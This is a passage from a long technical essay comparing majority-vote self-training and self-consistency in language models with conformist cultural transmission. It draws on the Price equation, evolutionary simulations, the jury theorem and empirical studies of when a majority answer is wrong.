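| 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is (0.432 − 0.288)/3, which is again 0.048, and this time all of it is transmission. Averaging the two sets of weights would give 0.024 for each term.

The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Model 5* classes conformity as a kind of "biased transmission", and its companion lesson *Model 4* uses that phrase interchangeably with "cultural selection". In Price's equation, though, transmission bias is the part of the change not due to selection, so the name "conformist transmission" doesn't imply that the change belongs in the transmission term.

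### What each convention is good for

Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, consider the choice largely conventional and note that genetics has the same ambiguity. Some genes get into more than their fair share of an organism's sperm or eggs. A biologist who counts organisms will call this a transmission bias, while one who counts sperm and eggs can call it selection. Baravalle and Luque classify a process as transmission if it changes a variant's content and as selection if it changes only how common the variant is. By this rule, conformity is frequency-dependent selection, and so is a majority vote, because it only returns answers that appear among the samples.

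Counting only adopted answers makes it easy to follow what happens to minorities. In the three-demonstrator model, the fitnesses are 1 + D(1 − p)(2p − 1) for A and 1 − Dp(2p − 1) for B. At D = 1, B's fitness is 0.88 when A has 60% of the population and 0.28 when A has 90%. The rule is the same in both cases, but B's fitness is lower in the second because a holder of B rarely meets another.

The convention also suits reinforcement learning, where an update multiplies the probabilities of responses the model could already give. When β = 1, the ideal update that He and colleagues derive raises the winner's share from 0.40 to 0.644. The winner then has a fitness of 1.61 and the other answers have a fitness of 0.59, a ratio of e^(1/β).

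Any measurable feature of a response can serve as the trait. Suppose that responses ending in A average 200 tokens and those ending in B average 150. If the lengths within each group stay the same, the vote of three raises the average length from 180 to 182.4 tokens, although nobody rewards length. If the trait is correctness and A is wrong, the covariance is −0.048, so accuracy falls by 4.8 percentage points.

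In *Cultural selection*, Lewens (2024) objects to this way of assigning fitness. Price's approach requires counting offspring independently of whether they resemble their parents. A deer's fawns are its offspring whether or not they run as fast as it does. But a sample in the first calculation counts as an ancestor only because the learner ended up with its answer, which makes the transmission term zero by construction. Lewens directs the criticism at El Mouden and colleagues' idea of fitness as influence. Baravalle and Luque credit a similar point to the philosopher Jonathan Birch and set it aside as a measurement problem.

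Giving every consulted sample equal weight avoids the objection, because a log of the vote records which samples took part regardless of what they answered. But a sample that answers $96 and loses the vote then gets credit for a third of a learner that answers $108. Lewens describes a human equivalent, a person whose behavior shocks observers so much that they do the opposite. Counting those observers as the person's cultural offspring gives high fitness to a behavior that nobody repeats.

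Equal weights are useful for isolating the learning rule. Unbiased copying gives zero for both the covariance and transmission terms, so with equal weights the transmission term measures exactly what the vote adds to random copying. If a program gave some samples more votes than others, the effect of that weighting would appear separately in the covariance term. The selection reading is more natural for studying which answers survive, and the transmission reading is more natural for comparing voting with other ways of learning. Neither reading can be evidence about how a model works internally.

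### Changes that come from other questions

Training on one question can change the answers to another, but the calculations so far treat each question as a closed population. Suppose a question's own votes would raise A's frequency from 0.60 to 0.648, but updates for other questions lower it to 0.618. If fitness reflects only the question's own votes, the covariance is still +0.048 and the transmission term is −0.030, so the total change is +0.018.

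One could instead define fitness as the new share divided by the old, which gives 1.03 for A and 0.955 for B. The whole +0.018 is then covariance, and the interference from other questions no longer appears separately. Fitness calculated from the votes is therefore better for studying this interference. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* discusses cases in which selection and transmission have opposite effects that cancel out. Here, a pull of −0.048 from other questions would hold A at 0.60 indefinitely, even though A kept winning its votes.

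The Price equation needs an extra term for immigrants, because they have no ancestors in the population. Baravalle and Luque describe one that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith introduced. This term is rarely necessary for the full distribution of a model's answers, since nearly every answer already has some tiny probability. It might be necessary for a record of 64 samples per round, because an answer can appear in one batch after being absent from all earlier ones.

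### Why the equation cannot forecast

The fitnesses of 1.08 and 0.88 were calculated from an outcome that was already known. Using them again for the next generation would give A a share of 0.693. The rule of three gives 0.716, because at a share of 0.648 the fitnesses are about 1.10 and 0.81. Predicting these new fitnesses requires the voting rule, which Price's equation does not contain. Biologists call this limitation dynamical insufficiency.

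Some critics conclude that the equation is trivial. Nettle grants that it is a tautology but defends it as a way to tell whether a known change came from selection or from something else. Baravalle and Luque add that it can point to causes not yet identified. If the known forces explain only part of a change, something else must explain the rest. In a training run, one could use the recorded votes to calculate how the votes alone should have changed each answer's frequency, and compare that with what happened. Any difference would have to come from the optimizer, the shared weights or some other cause.

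### Samples are not people

Nettle, also a coauthor of the 2014 paper, doubts that culture resembles genetic evolution closely enough for the comparison to help. Cells copy DNA so faithfully that the transmission term is usually near zero, and biologists can attribute most directional change to selection. People, however, reconstruct what they learn. In experiments where each person retells a story to the next, every version has exactly one descendant, so there is nothing to select. The stories still change in consistent directions, and in similar experiments, invented languages become grammatically regular within a few generations.

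Nettle also argues that inheritance requires influence to run one way, from identifiable ancestors to identifiable descendants. Two colleagues who revise a theory by email influence each other repeatedly, and neither is the other's ancestor. Even where influence runs one way, a song may draw a little on nearly every song its singer has heard. Nettle cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all.

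Majority-vote training partly escapes these objections. The samples do not influence one another, and those drawn before an update influence the model after it. In this respect the training fits the template better than human culture does. But the objection about too many parents seems stronger here. All the samples for a question affect the same weights, as do the samples for every other question in the batch, and most of what the model can do comes from its earlier training on text, so no particular response after the update descends from a particular one before it.

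Majority-vote training also takes a single vote per question and has no separate learners. People who end up with a minority practice can keep it for years, teach it to their children, or move somewhere it is common. A sample lasts for only one response, so a minority answer persists between updates only as the probability the model assigns to it.

Much of anthropologists' interest in conformity comes from models in which it keeps neighboring groups different, because newcomers adopt the local majority's habits. A single model answering a single prompt has only one group, so conformity can only reduce its variety. Sixty-four samples from one model also lack the separate experience that human demonstrators usually bring to the vote.

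One way to keep the comparison is to change what counts as an individual. Nettle considers treating performances of a song, rather than singers, as the members of the population. Samples from a model are much more like performances than like people. The nearest human equivalent to test-time reinforcement learning may be a musician who plays a passage 64 times, notes which version came out most often, and practices that one. Nettle thinks treating performances as individuals works when each one derives from a few earlier performances, and less well when it draws on everything the musician has heard.

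Defenders of the Price equation can reply that it requires little of a population. Baravalle and Luque list three conditions: change over time, a connection between earlier and later members, and a trait that a number can represent. A distribution of answers meets all three. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) further loosens the assumptions about ancestry by restating the equation with fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. It does so to cover natural selection, cultural selection and operant selection (the strengthening of behavior by its consequences). These replies show that the arithmetic applies to a language model, but the model still lacks separate learners and groups, so results about human societies that depend on them don't carry over.

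### A curve does not identify its cause

Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 individuals under ten conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. Eight conditions had no conformist rule, but in two of these, adoption plotted against frequency still fitted an S-curve better than a straight line. In one, individuals preferred a particular variant. In the other, everybody copied at random from a few fixed demonstrators, such as 5 of the 100. A group that small tends to be more uniform than the population, so its majority behavior spreads more than that behavior's frequency in the whole population would suggest.

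Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, traced the result for preferences to the way the simulations combined their data. Every run began near 50–50, and the preferred variant then spread, so frequencies of A above one half came almost entirely from runs in which individuals preferred A, and frequencies below one half from runs in which they preferred B. Pooling the runs joined two straight lines of different slopes into a roughly S-shaped curve. The S shape disappeared when Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting frequencies.

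In *Bugs and features. A reply to Smaldino et al. (2017)*, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2017) responded to an earlier version of the paper. They accepted the criticism as formally correct but defended the pooling because some field studies combine their data in the same way. Both sides agree that pooled data can mislead, so they disagree mostly about how often real studies resemble the simulations.

Pooling a benchmark's questions can also make training with an answer key look like conformity. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the leading answer has a share of 0.60 on every question and is correct on 80 of them. If training with an answer key, and no vote, raises the share of every correct answer by 0.05, the leading answers rise on 80 questions and fall on 20, so their average share goes from 0.60 to 0.63. Looking separately at the 20 questions where the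 leading answer is wrong shows the true cause, because a vote would usually have strengthened those answers.

That separation would not distinguish voting from a reward for confidence. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several such rewards that don't count answers. Some favor low entropy, where the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from all being equal. In He and colleagues' framework for such rewards, majority voting is the limiting case as the number of samples goes to infinity.

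In a simplified case, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share, p. The ideal update with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each share by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so the new share is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1 and two answers, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The update with β = 1 is exactly the conformist rule with f = 2 from *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, and β = 10 gives the weak version with f = 1.1. This confidence reward is therefore conformist by the definition from cultural evolution, even though no learner consults demonstrators.

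In practice, confidence rewards follow an answer's share less closely, because they usually depend on every token of a response. A fluent response that ends in a rare answer could receive a higher reward than a hesitant one that ends in the most common answer, which cannot happen under majority voting. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, minimizing entropy can eventually cause overconfidence, worse reasoning and the loss of words that mark transitions between steps. The conformist model describes the concentration of answers but not changes in wording.

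### Learning and selection in one equation

The most ambitious reply to the complaint about shared weights comes from the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes a step of learning or natural selection as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is a list of parameters, such as a network's weights or an animal's traits. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, the metric M rescales the step, b covers momentum and other changes that do not come directly from f, and ξ is noise. In a biological population, M is the matrix of variances and covariances among traits, because selection cannot change a trait that does not vary.

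Frank extends the Price equation from populations to single networks by applying it to the average of many parameter vectors, then shrinking the differences between the vectors until they are practically identical. In this limit, the regression slope of fitness on the parameters becomes an ordinary gradient, and a chosen metric replaces the population's covariances. The mathematics of selection can therefore be applied to a model with one set of weights.

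It is a good answer to that complaint, but it gives little support to the comparison with conformity in particular. The same form covers Newton's method, Bayesian updating and Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Training with an answer key fits it just as well as training on votes. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, so fitting it is not evidence that two processes have similar causes. Majority-vote training is conformist because an answer's expected reward depends on how common the answer already is.

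Frank's treatment of Bayesian updating makes that dependence easier to interpret. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the new data, so the likelihood plays the role of fitness. The ideal update of He and colleagues multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/β). A Bayesian would make the same change after seeing evidence that was e^(1/β) times as likely if the winner were correct as if it were wrong. But the vote counts the model's own answers, which the odds before the update already reflected. With β = 1, three updates with the same winner multiply its odds by about 20, as three independent pieces of such evidence would, although nobody has checked the answer.

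## When the most common answer is right: theory and measurement

Majority-vote training improves a model only if common answers tend to be correct. Human conformity raises the similar question of why natural selection would favor people who copy the majority when majorities can be wrong.

### Conformists who also look for themselves

Henrich and Boyd studied this with a simulation in which both the amount of copying and the strength of conformity can evolve. Several large groups each live in one of two environments, and each environment favors one of two behaviors. Each generation has four stages.

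1. Cultural transmission: each individual acquires a behavior from three random members of the group's previous generation, under the three-demonstrator rule with coefficient D.
2. Individual learning: each individual receives a noisy cue about the environment. A clear cue overrides the copied behavior, and an unclear one leaves it in place.
3. Migration: a fraction of each group moves to another group.
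4. Natural selection: individuals whose behavior suits the environment have a 1% advantage in survival.

The environment may then switch, which turns the useful behavior into the wrong one.

Genes determine D and how clear a cue must be before an individual acts on it. The second trait fixes L, the proportion of learning that comes from other people. Each trait has 20 possible levels, giving 400 genotypes, and at the start nearly everybody relies on individual learning alone. The parameter r, which ranges from 0.5 (a guess) to 1, is the chance of finding the right behavior from one's own cues. Henrich and Boyd's example of a lesson with r near 0.5 is that too much sun causes skin cancer decades later. Learning not to touch the radiator cap of an overheated engine is much easier, so r is higher. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations, usually for 300,000 generations each, and varied r, the migration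 rate, the number of groups, and the probability e that the environment stays the same from one generation to the next.

Strong conformity evolved under almost all conditions. With e between 0.98 and 0.80, conformity (D) settled just below its maximum of 1, and it stayed above 0.80 until e fell to about 0.60. Reliance on other people (L) fell much faster, from 0.67 at e = 0.98 to 0.20 at e = 0.70. So in fast-changing environments individuals rarely copied, but when they did, they copied the majority. A little migration was enough for strong conformity to evolve. Without any, D settled at lower values because most neighbors already behaved correctly, so copying any one of them worked nearly as well as copying the majority.

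The results for r are the most relevant to voting. D rose above 0.9 for every r from 0.618 to 0.945, so conformity helped even when individuals were only modestly better than chance. D was lower below that range, falling to a little above 0.60 at r = 0.54. Henrich and Boyd's explanation is that when individual learning is close to guessing, the most common behavior is hardly a better guide than a random person's behavior.

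### When the world changes

In an earlier version of the theory, environments varied from place to place but not over time. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that conformity strong enough to keep groups different should also stop a newly useful behavior from spreading, because right after an environment changes, that behavior is rare and the outdated one is common.

Henrich and Boyd answered with their simulation, in which environments change and strong conformity still evolves. A calculation from their equations shows why. At r = 0.841 and L = 0.67, about 32% of individuals find the right behavior on their own, fewer than 1% settle on the wrong one, and 67% copy. Suppose the environment changes and only 1% of the population has the behavior that is now right. With D = 1 and no migration or selection, that share rises to 32%, 49%, 65%, 80% and 92% over the next five generations.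 Individual learners bring it to the tipping point, and conformity then speeds its rise. If everybody copied, the share would fall from 1% to 0.03% in one generation.

Tooby's worry does come true if too few people learn from the environment themselves. If 10% do so, always correctly, and the other 90% conform, the right behavior rises to about 17% and stops there.

A model trained only on its own votes corresponds to the case in which everybody copies. The first vote does carry outside information, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text. But the later votes add no new observations, so if the wrong answer leads, nothing in the loop plays the part of the 32%. Henrich and Boyd's results therefore support copying a majority whose members keep checking the world. They don't support repeated copying without any checks. (Tooby's particular scenario matters less for mathematics,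 where answers do not go out of date, than for questions such as who currently holds an office.)

Conformity may also preserve traditions less well than both sides of this exchange assumed. The standard theory assumes that conformist learners identify the majority behavior without bias and copy it faithfully. Real learners have to infer the majority behavior from a few companions, and their inferences can err in a consistent direction. In models that include such a bias, even a weak bias makes conformity less able to sustain a tradition, and in many cases unable to sustain it at all.

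Suppose that, under the rule of three, a learner who would have adopted A ends up with B instead with probability b. If A's current share is p, its next share is (1 − b)(3p² − 2p³). With b = 0.05, A settles at 94%, provided it starts above 56%. If b exceeds one ninth, about 11%, A dies out even if everybody starts with it. A can survive a higher b when each learner has more demonstrators. With 64 per learner, b would have to exceed roughly a third for A to die out.

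In majority-vote training a program counts the votes, so a bias would probably enter through interference from training on other questions. That interference could replace a leading answer even while it keeps winning its votes. Lock-in is therefore less certain than the pure conformist formula implies, though the new answer may also be wrong.

### The jury theorem and the repeated juror

The classical argument for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that chooses between two verdicts, one of them correct. If the jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, that probability approaches 0.

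*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-consistency. If a model reaches the right answer more than half the time, a majority vote over enough samples will nearly always be right. The vote can succeed even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are spread over many values.

Samples from one model satisfy the independence condition in the narrow sense that no response depends on another once the question is fixed. But drawing 64 samples is more like asking one juror 64 times than asking 64 jurors, and repetition does not help if that juror has misread the evidence. The theorem's p becomes the share of samples that are correct on one question, and the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often to that question. A model's average accuracy over many questions therefore does not determine the accuracy of the vote.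 All three models in this invented example average 60% accuracy on 100 two-answer questions.

| Share of the correct answer | One sample | Vote with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on all 100 | 60% | 100% |
| 1.00 on 60, 0 on 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.90 on 50, 0.30 on 50 | 60% | 50% |

The jury theorem describes the model in the top row. The model in the bottom row is right more often than not, but voting lowers its accuracy.

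For the same reason, accuracy does not always keep rising with the number of samples, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a steady rise among the properties of self-consistency. Suppose a benchmark again has two possible answers per question, and the correct one has a share of 0.85 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. One sample is right 65% of the time, a vote of 5 is right 69% of the time, a vote of 15 about 67%, and a vote of 64 about 61%. The first few samples bring almost all the improvement on the easy questions, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling as more are added.

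*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found a similar pattern in practice, with gains that level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. It attributes the losses to noise on problems the models had already solved. But extra votes should not hurt accuracy on a question where the correct answer leads, which suggests another cause. Questions where a wrong answer leads by a small margin would produce the same decline.

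### The two parts of voting error

Wang and colleagues combine sampling luck and a wrong favorite answer, the two kinds of voting error they distinguish, in a single equation. They assume two possible answers and call the one that would win with unlimited samples the population majority. Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that a vote of n samples picks something other than the population majority. The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

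U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

U equals V if the population majority is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong. In both cases, the pseudo-label can differ from the population majority's answer only by chance in the draw.

Wang and colleagues also prove that V is at most exp(−2n(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the share of the correct answer. With 64 samples, the bound is 0.28 at a share of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the exact value of V is about 0.05 at both. But the pseudo-label is wrong 5% of the time at 0.6 and 95% of the time at 0.4. With 256 samples, V would fall below 0.001, so the pseudo-label would almost always be right at 0.6 and almost always be wrong at 0.4.

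Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 on 70% of a benchmark's questions and with probability 0.4 on the rest. A 64-sample vote then gives a wrong pseudo-label on 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95, or 32%, of the questions. Unlimited samples would lower this only to 30%. More questions of the same kind do not help either. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a model trained on such labels, and it includes the proportion of questions whose population majority is wrong, a term that more training data does not reduce.

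They conclude that nobody can generally detect a wrong population majority without outside information, so they design their method to limit the damage from sampling variation. The two-answer assumption makes the formula exact, but the distinction still holds with more than two answers.

### How often the majority is wrong

How often the majority is wrong therefore matters, and it varies greatly with the questions and the model. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

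Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because losses and gains have different limits. For example, a vote can lower accuracy by at most 40 percentage points when the correct answer has a share of 0.40 and another option leads, but it can raise accuracy by up to 70 points when the correct answer leads with a share of 0.30. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

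So the harm is widespread but smaller than the headline percentages suggest, since many of the losses occur on questions where a single sample would probably have been wrong too. For training, the vote's own error rate matters more. It was about 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so a training run on these questions would start with wrong pseudo-labels on roughly two thirds of them. Llama did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen result is stronger evidence about models that know something of the subject. Bahuguna had fixed the main predictions in advance based on 47 of the questions, and results on the other 151 confirmed them.

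Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested still smaller models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on grade-school and competition mathematics. They compared a vote of five samples with the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token. In eight settings of 200 problems each, voting corrected 4% to 12.5% of the answers and made 3% to 10.5% wrong that had been right. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven settings. It fell by 3 points in the eighth, which tested a compressed version of Qwen-2.5-0.5B on the competition problems, because voting corrected 4% of the answers there and made 7% wrong.

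Most of this harm came from narrow wins. In 80% to 90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes, and in 42% to 67% the correct answer was among the samples but lost. Yang and his coauthors doubt that taking more samples is the obvious remedy. Five samples are too few to show whether it would help, because an answer that wins with two votes may or may not be the one the model gives most often. Some of the harm is probably due to sampling variation, which more samples would reduce.

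Majority votes were right much more often when stronger models were tested on competition mathematics. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 questions from recent contests to three open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time on average, ranging from 69.6% to 84.2% across the models. The vote was therefore wrong on roughly one question in five, compared with nearly two in three for Bahuguna's models. The difference could come from the models, the subject or the answer format, since all three changed.

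Popular misconceptions are a special danger because a model's errors about them have a common source. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions, across 38 categories, that invite such errors. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were less truthful than smaller ones. Those scores are dated, but the cause of the errors still matters because self-consistency relies on samples making different mistakes, and a myth that recurs throughout the training text makes every sample prone to the same one.

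There is little direct evidence about votes on misconceptions. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a question about vaccine side effects on which two models gave cautious, accurate answers and a larger cluster of models repeated a myth. This is only one example, and the answers came from several models rather than from many samples of one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the case here. It audited errors on general-knowledge questions, such as where the ambulance originated, and drew three more samples for each. All three repeated the error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for a Claude Sonnet model. The counts are tiny, but they show that a unanimous vote can be wrong about simple facts, even for capable models.

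### What the size of the majority indicates

If wrong majorities were usually narrow, a training program could avoid most of them by skipping close votes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement predicts correctness, using 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants ran three sizes of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, drawing 50 samples per question in each run.

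Ding measured the association between agreement and correctness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if ranking the questions by either gives the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Agreement was more informative on AIME than on GPQA. This makes sense because each question has 999 possible wrong answers on AIME and only three on GPQA.

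GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the most consistent on GPQA, but its agreement had the weakest correlation with correctness, at 0.20. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, had a similar error rate at that level of agreement, 50%, but reached it in only half of its cases. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than the largest model and also reached such agreement less often. When mini was asked to reason step by step, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%, so how a model reaches its answers matters as well as its size.

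The course did not record exact model versions, and participants wrote their own prompts, so the 48% is less precise than the number of samples suggests. Ding later repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed version and prompt. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, and the two models were equally accurate.

Some agreement on multiple-choice questions is also unrelated to their content. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that shuffling the options in one of Ding's tests lowered the majority's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. A model that favors a particular letter can produce a large majority for it without any belief about the science.

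Bahuguna's data show how uneven the relationship can be. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the majority answer was correct.

| Majority's share of the samples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Qwen, very large majorities are right more often than small ones but still wrong nearly half the time. For Llama, the size of the majority makes no useful difference. Bahuguna also tried a rule that stops after 8 samples if at least three quarters agree and otherwise votes with all 64. It saved samples but gave practically the same accuracy as always voting with all 64.

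Stronger models make fewer errors, but they may make them just as consistently. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and others on financial questions, where GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten correctly. Of the remaining errors, 60% persisted in at least 80% of the reworded versions of the question. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict, so a vote between different companies' models would not have removed all of them. (This measured agreement across wordings rather than across repeated samples.)

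Tan and others, whose results Althoubi summarizes, studied the extreme case, errors on which all 15 samples for a question agreed. A detector that uses the spread of a model's answers to find errors scored 0.88 on ordinary errors but only 0.46 on these, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score below chance is to be expected, because unanimous errors look more certain than many correct answers do. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) draws on the same finding to argue that agreement overstates validity when no reference answer is available.

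This limits what a filter on vote size can do. The preference method of Prasad and colleagues skips weak majorities and gives wide margins more weight. This protects against sampling variation, since wide margins rarely result from luck. But it can backfire when the population majority is wrong, because a wrong answer with a wide margin passes the filter and receives extra weight. The method is probably worth using on open-ended mathematics, where agreement is a moderately good guide to correctness. The case for it is much weaker on multiple-choice science questions.

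### Why post-trained models gain less from voting

In early tests of self-consistency, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Few current models could gain that much. Companies now follow the initial training on text with extensive post-training, which includes imitation, preference and reinforcement learning. Post-training changes both how often a model errs and how varied its answers are.

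Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. They generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the final instruction-following model kept 34%. On grade-school mathematics, the 16 responses amounted to about 1.3 effectively different ones.

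Part of this loss comes from improvement, because removing errors removes variety. On those mathematics problems, a single response from the reasoning model is right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model. But correct responses also became less varied, and the share of the loss due to each cause differs from task to task. Training data mattered a great deal. The reasoning model lost most of its diversity when it learned to imitate just two teacher models, while versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of responses rather than the gain from voting, but voting can change little when the responses are nearly identical.

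Althoubi measured the gain itself and separated the effect of reasoning from differences between models. Qwen3 can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights, so the comparison holds everything else fixed. Two sizes of the model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. For every question with at least two wrong responses, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, drawn at random, give the same answer. This is close to the sum of squared shares in Denton and colleagues' formula, restricted to the errors.

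Reasoning raised this collision probability in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. On a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller model's rose from 0.379 to 0.509. An increase of that size can change the outcome of a vote. If the collision probability is C, no single wrong answer can account for more than √C of the errors. Suppose the correct answer has a share of 0.40. When C is 0.379, the most common wrong answer has at most 0.62 of the remaining 0.60, or 0.37 of all answers, so the correct answer wins. When C is 0.509, that limit rises to 0.43, and the correct answer may lose.

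Going from one sample to eight removed almost exactly a quarter of the errors on the competition problems, both for reasoning models and for models without reasoning. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 1.1 for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The preceding explanation would seem to account for this difference, but Althoubi rejects the comparison in points because the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time and so had fewer errors to fix.

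Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike, which hurts the vote, but it also leaves fewer questions on which errors can affect the result. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Strong models therefore show small gains mostly because little is left to fix. The vote has probably become less reliable on the hard questions that remain, but the small gains do not show that it has become less reliable overall.

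The gain from voting also limits what majority-vote training can achieve directly. A model that fitted its majority answers perfectly would give in one sample the answer it now needs a vote to reach. If voting adds one point, training on those votes can add only about one point on the same questions, unless learning from one question improves the answers to others.

Weighting votes by the model's confidence does not recover the rest. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3 model, high confidence, measured by the probability of the answer tokens, predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

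### When to override the vote

Choosing a minority answer can correct a wrong majority vote only if the right answer is among the samples. Ma and Zhang found the right answer among the 16 responses in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong (uncertainty range 32% to 56%). In the other cases, no method that chooses among existing answers could have helped.

They then tested methods that produce new answers, which could replace the majority answer only if at least k of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. Asking the same model to reason about the question eight more times helped very little. With k = 5, when the original vote was wrong, the new responses confirmed the mistake 31% of the time, failed to reach agreement 60% of the time, and replaced the answer only 4.5% of the time. With k = 7 or 8, there were no replacements. The repeated-juror argument predicts this, since the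 new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Computer programs did better. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to calculate the answer, ran them, and compared the outputs. With k = 5, this corrected 2.8 votes per 100 and spoiled 0.7. With k = 6, it corrected 2.6 and spoiled none. Most wrong votes still remained, often because too few programs produced a usable result.

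How much another model helped depended on its quality. More accurate helpers corrected up to 9 votes per 100, but combining a weaker model with a stronger one never clearly beat using the stronger one alone. For the weakest of the three models, the combination was less accurate than a vote among just eight of the helper's responses.

The programs might have helped even without being run, for instance because writing code makes a model approach a problem differently. Ma and Zhang checked this with one model on a separate, earlier set of questions. They compared running each program with asking the model to predict its output. Running the programs changed 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while predicting their output changed no votes. The 15 changes involve only five distinct questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

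Running a program resembles the individual learning in Henrich and Boyd's simulation, because the program's output does not depend on how often the model already gives that answer. The check is imperfect because the model still determines what the program calculates, and a program that solves the wrong problem can run without errors.

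## Training experiments: gains, collapse and the fate of minority answers

Basic TTRL raised accuracy on nearly every mathematics benchmark that Zuo and colleagues tried, even though it has no outside check. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training on each benchmark. AMC is an easier contest than AIME, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems.

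| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
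| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

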